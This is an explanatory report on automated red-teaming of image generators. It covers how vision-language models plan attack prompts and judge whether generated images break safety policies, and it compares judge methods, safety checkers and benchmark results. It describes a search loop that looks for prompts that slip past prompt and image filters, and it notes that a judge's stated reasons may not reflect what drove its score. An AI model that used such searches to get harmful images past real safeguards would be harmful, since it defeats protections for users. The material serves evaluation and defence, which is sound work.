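# Vision-language models as judges and planners in automated red-teaming of image generators

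## Image generators, safety policies and the red-teaming loop

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before other people do. Automated red-teaming of image generators uses software to search for prompts that make a generator violate its own safety policy. One model proposes prompts, the generator under test produces images from them, and another model decides whether each image violates the policy. The model that judges the images is now often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some systems also use a VLM to help plan the next attempt.

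A text-to-image generator takes a written prompt and returns a new image. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document released with the model, describes DALL·E 3 this way, and researchers still often use the model as a test case. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that OpenAI counts more than 3 billion new images a week across ChatGPT and its API. No outside party has audited that figure.

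The companies behind these systems publish usage policies that cover quite different kinds of content. For the benchmark *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the policies of four generators and three technology firms. They sorted the prohibited material into six categories (pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity) with 14 subcategories. The list covers images that have little in common visually, such as a recognisable cartoon character and a bloody wound.

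A category name is also too loose to score images against. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) found in *RISE*, a study of current commercial generators, that common judges became unreliable when the target was a vague notion of unsafe content. They therefore wrote a strict criterion for each category that defined one kind of violation. Their human annotators labeled each image "no or weak violation", "borderline" or "explicit violation", and only "explicit violation" counted as a success. A study that also counted borderline images would report a higher success rate from the same images.

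### Three layers of protection

Commercial generators usually combine three protections. A prompt filter refuses some requests before generation starts, training makes the generator less likely to draw prohibited content, and an output filter can withhold the finished image. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, represents such a system as a prompt checker, a generator and an image checker in sequence, where the user receives an image only if both checks are passed. In this report, "target" means the whole system, because anyone testing a commercial product tests all three protections together.

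OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the chain in a recent product. A language model first checks the request against policy. A second model, which handles both text and images, then examines everything the user has supplied, including any uploaded picture, and finally the output before the user sees it. This second model is a safety checker, a model that screens images in a product or dataset and blocks or flags violations. It may closely resemble the judge in a red-teaming study, but it is part of the system that the judge helps to test.

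OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate figures for the prompt and image layers. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to cause violations, and a grader model, using the consensus of ten judgements, marked 685 of them (22.0%) as violating policy. The image layer caught 598 of these. The prompt layer caught 529, of which the image layer had missed only 60. Together the layers caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

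OpenAI trained the product's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it generates an image, to turn hostile requests into safe images, and the grader marked only 6.7% of its images as violations. The filters caught 87.5% of these, a smaller share than in the other mode, but the final share of safe outputs was almost the same (99.2%, against 99.1% in the other mode). The thinking mode would therefore look weaker if judged only by the filters' catch rate. All of these figures depend on a model's verdicts. OpenAI calls the catch rate "recall", but it is measured against that grader's verdicts, without human labels.

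### Classifiers and vision-language models

Before VLMs, the usual tool for checking images was a classifier, a model that developers train on labelled examples to score each of a fixed set of categories. One example is NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector that appears in many red-teaming papers. A classifier can measure only the categories in its set. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a moderation service that scores 13 fixed categories, only six of which accept images. Those six cover self-harm, sexual content and violence, so a hateful image would get no hate score.

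A VLM combines a language model with an image encoder, so it can answer questions about a picture in words. The tester can give it a criterion in plain language and change the criterion without training a new model. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over classifiers, which depend on large predefined training sets and perform poorly on unfamiliar content or under a revised policy. But they note that somebody has to write the policy text carefully.

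More flexible models do not always give better verdicts. In text moderation, OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons directly from a written policy, and that the reasoning model can be slow and use a lot of computing power. Whether the same holds for images has to be tested separately, but there is no reason to assume that the newer type of model is always better.

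### One cycle of the loop

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview of red-teaming for language models, describes a loop in which an attacker submits a prompt, the target responds, an evaluator assesses the response, and the assessment goes back to the attacker. Image studies have adopted this loop with small changes.

1. The planner, the model that reads earlier attempts and their results and decides what to try next, proposes a prompt. In some systems the planner chooses only the direction and a separate prompt writer produces the wording.
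2. The target returns an image or a refusal.
3. The judge compares the image with the criterion and returns a score, often with a short explanation. (How it arrives at the score is the subject of the next section.)
4. The program stores the prompt, the outcome, the score and the reasons, and passes them to the planner for the next cycle.

If the criterion is graphic violence and the image shows red liquid on a floor, a judge might return 0.4 out of 1 and remark that the liquid could be paint and that no injury is visible. The score ranks this attempt above one that scored 0.1, and the remark identifies which part of the criterion the image failed to meet. A refusal provides much less information because there is no image to assess, and most attempts on well-protected systems fail in some way. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave partial successes intermediate scores because a plain yes or no would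 have given their search very little guidance.

VLMs can fill several of these roles, and studies divide the work differently. In the RISE system, a text-only language model does the planning and writes the prompts, while a VLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as judge. The planner receives scores and the judge's written reasons but no images, so it relies on the judge's descriptions even when they are wrong.

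In *ART*, a 2024 system by Li, Chen and colleagues, a VLM looked at each image together with its prompt and advised on the next step, and a text-only model wrote the prompts. A group of conventional detectors judged the results only after all the rounds had finished, so their scores did not steer the search. Li and colleagues split the work because a single VLM that both understood the images and wrote the prompts would have needed better training data and a larger model. *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, from 2025, gives a VLM a larger role, using it to analyse pairs of prompts and images and guide the rewriting.

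### Three outcomes that studies sometimes merge

When a paper reports that an attempt "succeeded", it may mean that the target did not block the request, that the image matches the request, or that the image violates the policy. Each of these can be true without the others.

OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 show how far apart the first and the third can be. On prompts designed to cause violations, one of the product's two models returned a safe image 77.0% of the time, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and a violating image got through in 1.09% of cases. The success rate would be about 78% if a study counted every unblocked request, but about 1% if it counted only violations. The gap is wider for prompts about political content, with roughly 91% unblocked and 0.35% violating. OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may contain errors, but plausible error rates would not close gaps this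 large.

Another test is whether the image matches the prompt, which researchers commonly measure with CLIP, a model that scores how similar an image is to a piece of text. A high score means that the image resembles the description, but it is little evidence of whether the image violates a policy. An image can also violate a policy through content the prompt doesn't describe. Li and colleagues looked specifically for these cases, in which an ordinary user enters a harmless prompt and receives a harmful image.

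*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports the bypass rate, a similarity score and the rate of unsafe images separately. Jin and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if it passes both checkers, the judge labels the image harmful, and the image fits the original prohibited request. By contrast, *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) measures effectiveness by the bypass rate for safety filters and by average CLIP similarity to the original request for safety-trained generators. Neither figure shows that an image broke a policy, so comparing either with a violation rate from another paper would be a mistake.

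### Why people do not label everything

Human judgement is the standard against which researchers check these systems, but using people instead of a model to judge every image would be expensive and slow. Purpura and colleagues observe that the expense of human annotation limits the number and variety of test cases. OpenAI's evaluation of Images 2.0 covered 10,056 images in its two modes, which at ten judgements each comes to about 100,000 verdicts. The planner also has to wait for a result before it can choose its next attempt. A single RISE search makes 2,500 calls to the target, so a search that paused for a person after each one would take weeks.

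Red-teaming also affects the people who do it, because the images it is meant to produce include gore, self-harm and sexual material. Li and colleagues argue that open crowdsourcing makes it hard to protect workers' welfare, and that cultural differences between evaluators can bias the labels.

Human labels are still necessary. When Jin and colleagues had people re-examine I2P, a widely used set of supposedly harmful prompts, the annotators reclassified 36.3% of them as safe or irrelevant. The practical compromise is to have people label a sample and measure the judge against it. Kharlapenko and colleagues did this with about 1,300 images, and also had people review the positives behind their main results.

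### Measuring a judge

In a hypothetical example, people label 100 images and find 10 violations. The judge then scores the same images, and every image that scores at or above a chosen threshold is flagged.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violation (human label) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable (human label) | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The standard measures follow from these counts:

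- The base rate is the share of all images that are violations: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that are violations: 8 of 17, or 47%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the judge flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable images that the judge flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.59. It is high only when both are high.

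Accuracy is a poor measure here because this judge classifies 89 images correctly, fewer than the 90 that a judge would get right by never flagging anything.

Precision also depends on the base rate, so it can change when a judge moves from one target to another. If 50 of the 100 images were violations and the judge kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag 40 violations and 5 acceptable images. Precision would rise from 47% to 89%, although the judge would be no better than before. Moving the threshold does change the judge's behaviour. At a higher threshold, the judge flags fewer images, which lowers the false positive rate and usually raises precision, but it also misses some violations it would otherwise have flagged.

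Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a study counts as producing a violation. In the sample, it is 10% by human label and 17% by the judge's flags, a difference discussed in a later section. The rate also depends on what a study counts as one attempt. Kharlapenko and colleagues generate three images per prompt and count the prompt as a success if any image reaches their threshold of 0.7. Zhang and colleagues generate two images per prompt, and *Mind the Gap* gives results for one and for four.

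Generating more images per prompt raises the chance that at least one is a violation. If each image had an independent 10% chance of being a violation, the chance of at least one among *k* images would be 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 19% for two images, 27% for three and 34% for four. Images from the same prompt are not independent, so the actual increase varies. In one run that Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored, 2.9% of the images and 6.7% of the prompts were successes.

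## How a vision-language model reaches a verdict on an image

A VLM produces text, so the tester has to decide how to turn that text into a verdict. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang et al., 2026) sorts existing judges into three families. The first uses the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, the second splits the criterion into smaller questions and combines the answers, and the third asks the model directly for a score.

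An invented example, with made-up scores, can be run through all three. The criterion is that no image may show a person with a visible open wound, and the image shows a cook with red sauce on both hands. The correct verdict is "acceptable", but a judge that reacts to the general look of an injury will get it wrong, because the picture shows a person with something red and wet on bare skin.

### The probability of an answer

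A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A judge of this type asks one question about the whole image and uses the probability of a chosen answer as its score:

*s* = P(answer | image, question)

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) applies this formula to the match between an image and a text. It uses the probability of "Yes" in response to a question about whether the figure shows the text. A safety judge can use the same method with a question about the violation. Some judges instead use a question about whether the image complies with the policy, so a high score means a safe image. It helps to check whether high scores in a paper mean safe or unsafe.

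Suppose the model is asked whether the cook's picture shows a person with a visible open wound. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.52 and "No" 0.28, with the other 0.20 going to tokens that begin other replies. The raw score is 0.52. Some programs instead divide the probability of "Yes" by the sum for "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.52 ÷ 0.80 = 0.65. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore flag the picture only if the score is rescaled. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) keep the raw score in *DEPICT*, a study of how to score image-text match, to penalize replies that don't answer the question. Both choices are defensible, but a threshold set for one doesn't carry over to the other.

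This procedure takes little compute because the model has to produce only one token. It requires access to the probabilities, which anyone who runs an open model can read, but a company that offers its model over an API may return only the text. The score also doesn't show what produced it. The cook's 0.65 could come from the sauce or from a knife on the counter. It also doesn't mean that 65% of such images show wounds, since establishing that would require a comparison with human labels.

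### Smaller questions with combined answers

Decomposition replaces the single question with several narrower ones. Each answer gets its own score, and a rule for aggregation combines them:

*s* = Agg(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

*TIFA* (2023), an early question-based method, measures how well an image matches its prompt. One model uses the prompt to write multiple-choice questions and their expected answers, a second model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. For a safety judge, the questions come from the policy instead of the prompt.

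The rule about wounds might become three questions: whether a person is visible (0.99), whether there is something red on the person's body (0.90), and whether the skin is visibly broken (0.40). A violation requires all three, so the program should check each score against a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the last condition fails and the program clears the cook. Averaging the scores would give 0.76, and the program would probably flag him. Averaging makes sense for image-text match, where a picture with four of five requested objects is mostly right, but a picture that meets only two of three conditions for a violation is still acceptable.

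The split can also go wrong. If the list left out the question about broken skin, the cook would still be flagged, even if the model answered the other two questions correctly and the program combined the answers correctly. The same mistake would recur on every similar image, so it is worth having a person read the list before anyone uses it.

Exceptions cause a further problem. If the rule allowed wounds covered by a dressing, answering "no" to "does a dressing cover the wound?" would indicate a violation. A program that counts every "yes" towards a violation would get this backwards. Ramos and colleagues measured the effect on a test in which a program picks the right caption for an image from four, some containing negations. A method that always treated "yes" as the expected answer chose correctly 19% of the time, below the 25% that guessing would achieve.

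Their remedy was to have the same model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone, and to reward agreement:

*a* = *p*(image) × *p*(text) + *q*(image) × *q*(text)

Here *p* is the probability of "yes" and *q* the probability of "no", so two matching "no" answers count as much as two matching "yes" answers. With the same questions and model, accuracy rose to 88%. For a safety policy, it may be simpler to record by hand which answer each question expects.

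### A direct request for a score and a reason

The remaining procedure puts the criterion and the instructions into one prompt and takes the score from the reply:

*s* ← model(image, judge prompt)

It works with any VLM, because the program needs nothing except text. The judge in the RISE study is of this type.

For the cook, the reply might be "0.4: red liquid on both hands, no clear cut". It isn't obvious what 0.4 measures. It could reflect doubt about whether there is a wound, but a picture of a small, unmistakable cut might also get 0.4 because the injury is mild. Only the picture of the cut breaks the rule as written.

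Defining each level in words reduces this ambiguity. *VQ-VA World* (2025), a project on answering visual questions with images, used a VLM to grade its material on three levels. An item gets 0 if it is off-topic or contradictory, 1 if it fails any listed check or leaves any doubt, and 2 if it passes every check. A scale for wounds could use the three labels from the RISE study, with each label defined for wounds. The model may still apply the definitions inconsistently, and its replies can vary between calls, so some testers take several judgements per image.

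### Costs and accuracy compared

Ramos and colleagues compared single-question and decomposed scoring on the same models, though only for image-text match. With Qwen3.5-27B, the single question agreed better with human ratings on two of three datasets, with rank correlations of 0.698 against 0.546 and 0.656 against 0.636 (1 would mean an identical ranking). On the third, the decomposed method that always expects "yes" did better, at 0.762 against 0.737. Averaging the single-question score with the team's own agreement score did better than either baseline on all three datasets, but the gain was statistically clear on only one.

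Asking the single question took about 0.10 seconds per image-text pair, the older decomposed method took 0.36, and the combination took 0.49. Most of the extra time went to writing the questions. A safety judge can write its questions once per rule and reuse them on every image, so the difference should be smaller for a safety judge.

| Procedure | What the program needs | Calls per image and rule | How the cook could be flagged by mistake |
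|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | One, a single token long | Red hands raise the probability of "Yes" |
| Decomposition | Short answers or their probabilities | One per smaller question | No question about broken skin, or an average over the answers |
| Direct prompt | Text only | One longer reply, or several if the tester repeats it | A high score on a scale with no defined levels |

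### CLUE step by step

*MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, short for "Constitutional MLLM Judge", a method developed mainly at Meta. "MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model, which here means the same as VLM. The aim was to judge images against a list of safety rules, called a "constitution", without first paying people to label training examples. CLUE does this by combining smaller questions, answer probabilities and written reasoning.

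CLUE begins by rewriting vague rules. A language model rates how objective each rule is from 1 to 10, and CLUE revises any rule rated below 9 until it reaches 9. One rule about injuries that "appear shocking" and seem likely to cause imminent death scored 7. The new version, which scores 9, refers to visible, bloody injuries that indicate imminent death "based on the severity of the injury". This wording still leaves a good deal to judgement, so the model's rating is a rough guide at best.

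Wang, Hu and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting one rule about the posture of people in swimwear. Accuracy rose from 74% to 98% when they replaced the words "in a suggestive way" with an angle of more than 90 degrees. An angle is easier to check than suggestiveness, but the new rule prohibits something slightly different, and some suggestive images will fall outside it. Whoever adopts the new rule has to decide whether it still expresses the policy.

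The next step removes rules that have nothing to do with the image. CLIP measures how similar the image is to each rule, and CLUE drops every rule with a similarity of 0.22 or less. This is much faster than a call to a VLM. It removed 67% of the rules and kept 96.6% of those that the images actually violated. The missing 3.4% matter because no later step can recover a dropped rule. In the example of the cook, this step would probably keep the rule about wounds and drop a rule about people on fire.

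CLUE then uses a language model to extract each rule's preconditions, the conditions that must all hold for a violation. It does this once per rule and stores the result. For the rule on fatal injuries, the model produced "people are visible or animals are visible", "the body has suffered visible, bloody injuries" and "the injuries seem to cause imminent death". Without this step, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.7% with the VLM InternVL2-8B, and from 86.2% to 82.2% with the larger LLaVA-v1.6-34B.

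For each precondition, CLUE prompts the model with a yes-or-no question and computes the rescaled probability described above, P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)). Wang, Hu and colleagues found two biases that make the obvious cut-off of 0.5 unreliable.

One comes from language. InternVL2-76B, the largest model in the study, gave scores below 0.5 to many images that did show fatal injuries, apparently because such a statement is improbable in its training data. CLUE therefore asks the same question with the image removed and compares the two scores. If *M* is the score with the image and *M*₀ the score without it, the published thresholds come to:

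- the precondition fails if *M* < 0.7 × *M*₀;
- the precondition holds if *M* > 0.8 + 0.2 × *M*₀;
- anything between is uncertain.

In the cook example, the question about broken skin scored 0.40. If the score without the image were 0.20, the precondition would fail below 0.14 and hold above 0.84, so 0.40 would leave it undecided.

The other bias comes from the rest of the image. InternVL2-8B reported a slit throat in a picture of an animal with blood on its feet and on the ground but no wound to the throat. To correct for this, CLUE uses an object detector to find the region the question is about, then scores the image again with that region removed. If the score drops by more than 0.6, CLUE treats the precondition as met. For example, if removing the cook's hands lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.25, the drop of 0.15 is too small to settle the question.

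A drop of more than 0.6 is possible only if the original score was above 0.6, so probabilities alone can't confirm a real wound that scores below 0.5. A simple 0.5 cut-off would reject that wound, but this method gives it a closer look unless its score falls under the lower limit. Much of the benefit seems to come from this. When Wang, Hu and colleagues removed the corrected probability step, the accuracy of InternVL2-8B fell from 87.4% to 66.6%. The region test on its own contributed much less, raising recall from 90.5% to 91.2% and cutting the number of longer checks per image from 1.32 to 1.16.

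CLUE runs those longer checks last, and only for preconditions that remain uncertain. The model first reasons freely about the image, then condenses its answer and reason into a fixed format. For the cook, it might describe smooth skin, sauce on the fingers and a pan of tomatoes, and answer "no". If any one precondition fails, CLUE judges that the image does not break that rule.

### CLUE's results

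Wang, Hu and colleagues built their own test set, OS Bench, because they knew of no public dataset with objective rules. It has 14 rules, about 700 violating images and about 700 safe ones. A diffusion model generated all the images from prompts that a language model had expanded. The safe images were borderline cases that came close to breaking a rule. The team discarded images that were low quality or didn't fit their prompts, which probably removed some of the ambiguous images that red-teaming produces in large numbers.

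The CLUE paper compares its method with two simpler approaches on the same four VLMs. One was to ask the model whether the image showed anything unfit for public viewing, and the other was to give it the whole list of rules at once. The table shows F1 for the whole-list approach and for CLUE.

| Model | Whole list, direct answer | Whole list, step-by-step reasoning | CLUE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.534 | 0.403 | 0.866 |
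| InternVL2-8B | 0.487 | 0.573 | 0.879 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.705 | 0.410 | 0.871 |
| InternVL2-76B | 0.846 | 0.809 | 0.949 |

CLUE helped the small models most. Asking for step-by-step reasoning over the whole list made three of the four models worse, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Four older or fine-tuned safety checkers reached at most 0.515 on the same images. Their developers had trained them on other rules, so this result mainly shows that the checkers don't transfer well to a new policy.

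The results for single rules are less one-sided. InternVL2-76B classified every image for the fatal-injury rule correctly when given the plain question about unfit content, and 96.3% of them correctly with CLUE. CLUE also did worse than simpler prompts on decayed bodies. But on a rule against two people touching on a bed, accuracy was 48.8% with the plain question and 98.8% with CLUE. The model evidently already treats gore as unfit for the public, and the written rule matters most where the policy prohibits something the model would otherwise accept.

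Half the images in OS Bench are violations, which makes precision higher than it would be if violations were rarer. CLUE's best result (95.9% recall and 94.8% accuracy) implies a false positive rate of about 6% and precision of about 94%. If only one image in ten were a violation, the same recall and false positive rate would give precision of about 63%. Precision could be higher in practice because ordinary safe images are easier to judge than the borderline ones in the benchmark, but a red-teaming search also tends to produce borderline images.

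CLUE is also slow. It took 22 seconds per image with InternVL2-8B on one Nvidia A100 processor and 102 seconds with InternVL2-76B on four. At 102 seconds per image, judging one image for each of the 2,500 calls in a RISE search would take almost three days. CLUE is therefore easier to use for checking results afterwards than for guiding a search.

### Later tests with newer models and harder rules

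Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, tested an adapted version of CLUE with a newer VLM, Gemma 4 26B. Their benchmark has about 24,000 violating images and 10,000 difficult safe ones, and takes its rules from the US Food and Drug Administration's Food Code, the New York City building code, Meta's content standards and the UK advertising code. They compared the adapted CLUE with a prompt containing the rules and with their own method, GUARDEN. F1 scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

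| Domain | Direct prompt | Adapted CLUE | GUARDEN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food safety | 45.4 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| Construction safety | 78.6 | 72.1 | 86.4 |
| Platform content | 26.6 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Advertising | 57.1 | 44.2 | 74.9 |

CLUE was better than the direct prompt in two domains and worse in the other two. Its weakness is clearest in advertising, where it scored 78.5 on the simplest third of the rules and 27.1 on the most complex third, which contain exceptions, conditions and references to other rules. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to CLUE's flat list of preconditions, which doesn't preserve the logic between them. They were testing a competitor to their own method and had replaced several of CLUE's parts, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The decline on complex rules is still plausible, since one would expect it when a decomposition loses an exception.

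GUARDEN turns each rule into a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". One model proposes each split, and a second scores it and sends back criticism. Without this second model, F1 on platform content fell from 69.0 to 46.3. How a rule is split can evidently matter as much as the model that looks at the image.

Kim and colleagues also paired images from the platform domain with rules that didn't apply to them. For images with blood or injuries, the direct prompt wrongly reported a violation in 20.3% of pairs, and GUARDEN did so in 7.2%.

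The difficulty persisted with more capable models. Kim and colleagues directly prompted eight large commercial and open models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. None scored above 39.1 on platform content, though seven scored between 76 and 83 on construction safety. Newer versions of several of these models have since come out and may do better.

*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) examined where such decisions fail. It breaks public platform policies into 93 small rules and 92 relations between them, and tests models on 2,166 expert-reviewed cases of images with text. The models could find part of the relevant evidence but often failed to combine it into a justified decision. Stating the rules explicitly or asking for reasoning did not consistently help. This supports having a program combine the evidence, as CLUE and GUARDEN do, provided that somebody has checked the program's logic.

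### Why a written reason is not proof

A vision-language model generates the reason for its verdict, such as "blood is visible on the hands", in the same way as any other text, by choosing likely tokens one after another. Nothing in this process requires the reason to describe the computation behind the score. For example, the model could flag an image of a cook because of a knife on the counter and still give blood as the reason, since people usually mention blood when they write about images of wounds.

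The model's stated reason can influence its score only if the reason comes first, because the model then produces the score from text that includes the reason. Asking for the reason first is therefore sensible, but other features of the image may still have a larger effect on the score.

A better way to test the model's stated reason is to change the image. If the reason refers to the hands, the tester can remove the hands and ask again. If the score hardly changes, the hands probably had little effect on it. CLUE's region test works this way, although Wang, Hu and colleagues used it to correct scores, not to check whether the model's explanations were true. The test is imperfect because a picture with a piece missing is unusual, and that alone may change the score.

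Decomposition gives a more dependable record of how the verdict was reached. If the program flags the cook because the model answered "yes" to the question about broken skin, that answer determined the verdict, and a person can look at the picture and see that the answer is wrong. Why the model answered "yes" remains unknown. With a direct prompt, the tester has only the model's own explanation. In a system like RISE, where the planner never receives the image, a false explanation can lead the planner to focus its next attempts on a detail that had no effect on the score.

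## Models trained as safety checkers, and their use in products

A general-purpose VLM can judge images from a prompt alone, but a developer with labelled images can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples of the task. The resulting safety checker does one job and can be small enough to run on every image a product handles. However, it may apply the policy it learned in training even when its prompt gives a different one. This matters in red-teaming because each study has its own criteria.

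### How LlavaGuard learned to check images

Each training example consists of an image, the text of a policy and the correct answer. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the correct answer a higher probability, usually by reducing a loss:

loss = −log P(answer | image, policy)

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so examples that the model gets badly wrong add the most to the loss.

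In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained early safety checkers that later teams still test against. They fine-tuned two open VLMs, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 4,571 examples. Their policy has nine categories, each listing what an image should not contain and what it can contain. An operator can change the policy by moving an item from one list to the other. Each model returns a rating of "safe" or "unsafe", a category and a written reason in separate fields.

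Human annotators supplied the ratings and categories in LlavaGuard's training data. Writing reasons by hand would have taken too long, so a model wrote them to fit the correct rating and category, which were given in its prompt. LlavaGuard gives its own reason after the rating, so the reason cannot affect the rating. People who reviewed its output agreed with 88% of the ratings and 81% of the reasons.

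Helff and colleagues added "policy exceptions" to make the model's ratings depend on the policy text. They took images that broke a rule, changed the prompt to permit that category of content, and changed the correct rating to "safe". In other examples, they permitted up to three unrelated categories and left the rating at "unsafe", so the model couldn't learn that any exception makes an image acceptable.

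On the LlavaGuard team's own test set, the larger LlavaGuard model had 91.4% recall and 88.0% precision, compared with 56.0% and 81.1% for GPT-4o. LlavaGuard had the advantage of training on the same categories and style of labels as the test set.

### Larger training sets, labelled mostly by models

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of safety checkers that Ant Group introduced in June 2026. The training data contains about 600,000 samples with images and 2.5 million with text only. For data without usable labels, the team had several open models label each sample and kept it only when the models agreed. On an internal set with human labels, this procedure matched the human label of "safe" or "unsafe" more than 90% of the time, and SingGuard may have learned the remaining errors.

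SingGuard takes a list of rules and returns a verdict and the title of any rule the content breaks. In its slow mode, it also goes through the rules one by one. Many training samples appear under several policies, and the label is recalculated for each policy.

The verdict is the first word of the reply, so the reasoning that follows can end up justifying it. Bai and colleagues tried to prevent this in a second stage of training, where a program scored complete answers and rewarded the better ones. They excluded the first word from this training so the model could learn to correct a wrong verdict. Reasoning still made little difference on images. Average F1 was 0.906 in the fast mode and 0.912 in the slow mode, while the time per sample rose from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds.

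*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a training set of 1.5 million instances, about 229,000 of which concern an image alone. It replaces the usual two labels with five ordered levels of risk. The paper's checkers use 15 fixed harm categories, so they adapt less easily than SingGuard to a tester's new policy.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each labeled the images, and the team discarded those on which the two models disagreed. Human reviewers checked 4,500 instances of all kinds and found 94.3% correct. Discarding disagreements makes the labels cleaner but, as with OS Bench, probably removes many borderline images.

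The SafeAtlas checkers turn their probabilities for the five levels into a score from 0 to 100:

*s* = 100 × (*μ* − 1) ÷ 4

Here *μ* is the average level, weighted by probability. A model that divides its probability equally between levels 3 and 4 has a *μ* of 3.5 and a score of 62.5. When two items' scores differed by at least 50 points, people ranked the items in the same order as the scores 96.6% of the time. When the difference was under 5 points, they did so 34.4% of the time, partly because they could call a tie. A planner that treats a rise from 41 to 44 as progress may well be responding to noise.

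### Results on images without text

Bai and colleagues tested checkers on six image sets, with no accompanying user request. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models. The first column of figures is the macro-average, which weights each set equally regardless of size.

| Model | Average | Weapons | Violence | Crime scenes | Pornography | Hateful memes | UnsafeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
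| SingGuard-4B | 0.9141 | 0.9765 | 1.0000 | 0.9390 | 0.9188 | 0.8504 | 0.8002 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.8570 | 0.9028 | 0.8515 | 0.8093 | 0.8693 | 0.8675 | 0.8417 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.8114 | 0.8675 | 0.8769 | 0.8397 | 0.8634 | 0.8779 | 0.5427 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.7814 | 0.9162 | 0.9913 | 0.6713 | 0.8731 | 0.6587 | 0.5779 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.4699 | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.7188 | 0.8284 | 0.6498 | 0.4323 |

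The pornography set is DeepGHS NSFW, and the memes come from Facebook's Hateful Memes. The weapons set derives from Open Images, and the crime-scene and violence sets derive from COCO. Both Open Images and COCO are large public image collections.

SingGuard's developers ran these tests themselves. Its training data covered the same kinds of content, and the team could train on the separate training portion of any dataset that had one. About four fifths of SingGuard-4B's lead over GuardReasoner-VL, an open checker that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, comes from the crime-scene and violence sets. GuardReasoner-VL did better on UnsafeBench and on hateful memes. The results suggest that SingGuard is a good checker for familiar categories, but they are weak evidence of how well it would apply a new criterion.

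Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations that include images. It scored 96.2 out of 100 on one set of harmful text requests, but it almost completely failed on weapons and violence, and two other teams found similar failures. Helff and colleagues measured a recall of 0.56% on their test set, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured an F1 of zero on three sets of images. A study that used the model to judge generated images would report a low attack success rate in many categories, whatever the target generator produced.

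Its successor, Llama Guard 4, is also weak on images alone. In the SafeAtlas tests, it scored 26.4 on HarmImageTest and 18.3 on LlavaGuard's test set, while the 8-billion-parameter SafeAtlas checker scored 68.4 and 71.7. LlavaGuard scored higher on its own test set, at 75.6. The SafeAtlas team used validation data to choose a separate threshold for its checker on each benchmark where it could, which may have helped the checker against models that return only "safe" or "unsafe".

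### UnsafeBench and the missing policy

UnsafeBench is a public set of real-world and AI-generated images, with 8,109 for training and 2,037 for testing. It has no explicit policy text, so testers who want to prompt a VLM must supply one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's content policy.

This may help explain a large conflict between published results. GuardReasoner-VL has an F1 of 0.842 on UnsafeBench in the SingGuard tests, but *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives its 7-billion-parameter version 38.9 out of 100. Llama Guard 4 scores 0.485 in the first and 7.1 out of 100 in the second. Different policy prompts are a plausible cause, though differences in how the programs read the answers could also matter. Either way, a checker's UnsafeBench score is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

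Overall scores also hide large differences between categories. The strongest checker that Piao and colleagues trained scored 89.0 on sexual content and 50.6 on hate. Stable Diffusion's older built-in filter scored 78.5 on sexual content, higher than two VLM checkers: Google's ShieldGemma 2 (72.9) and QwenGuard-7B (51.2), a relative of LlavaGuard.

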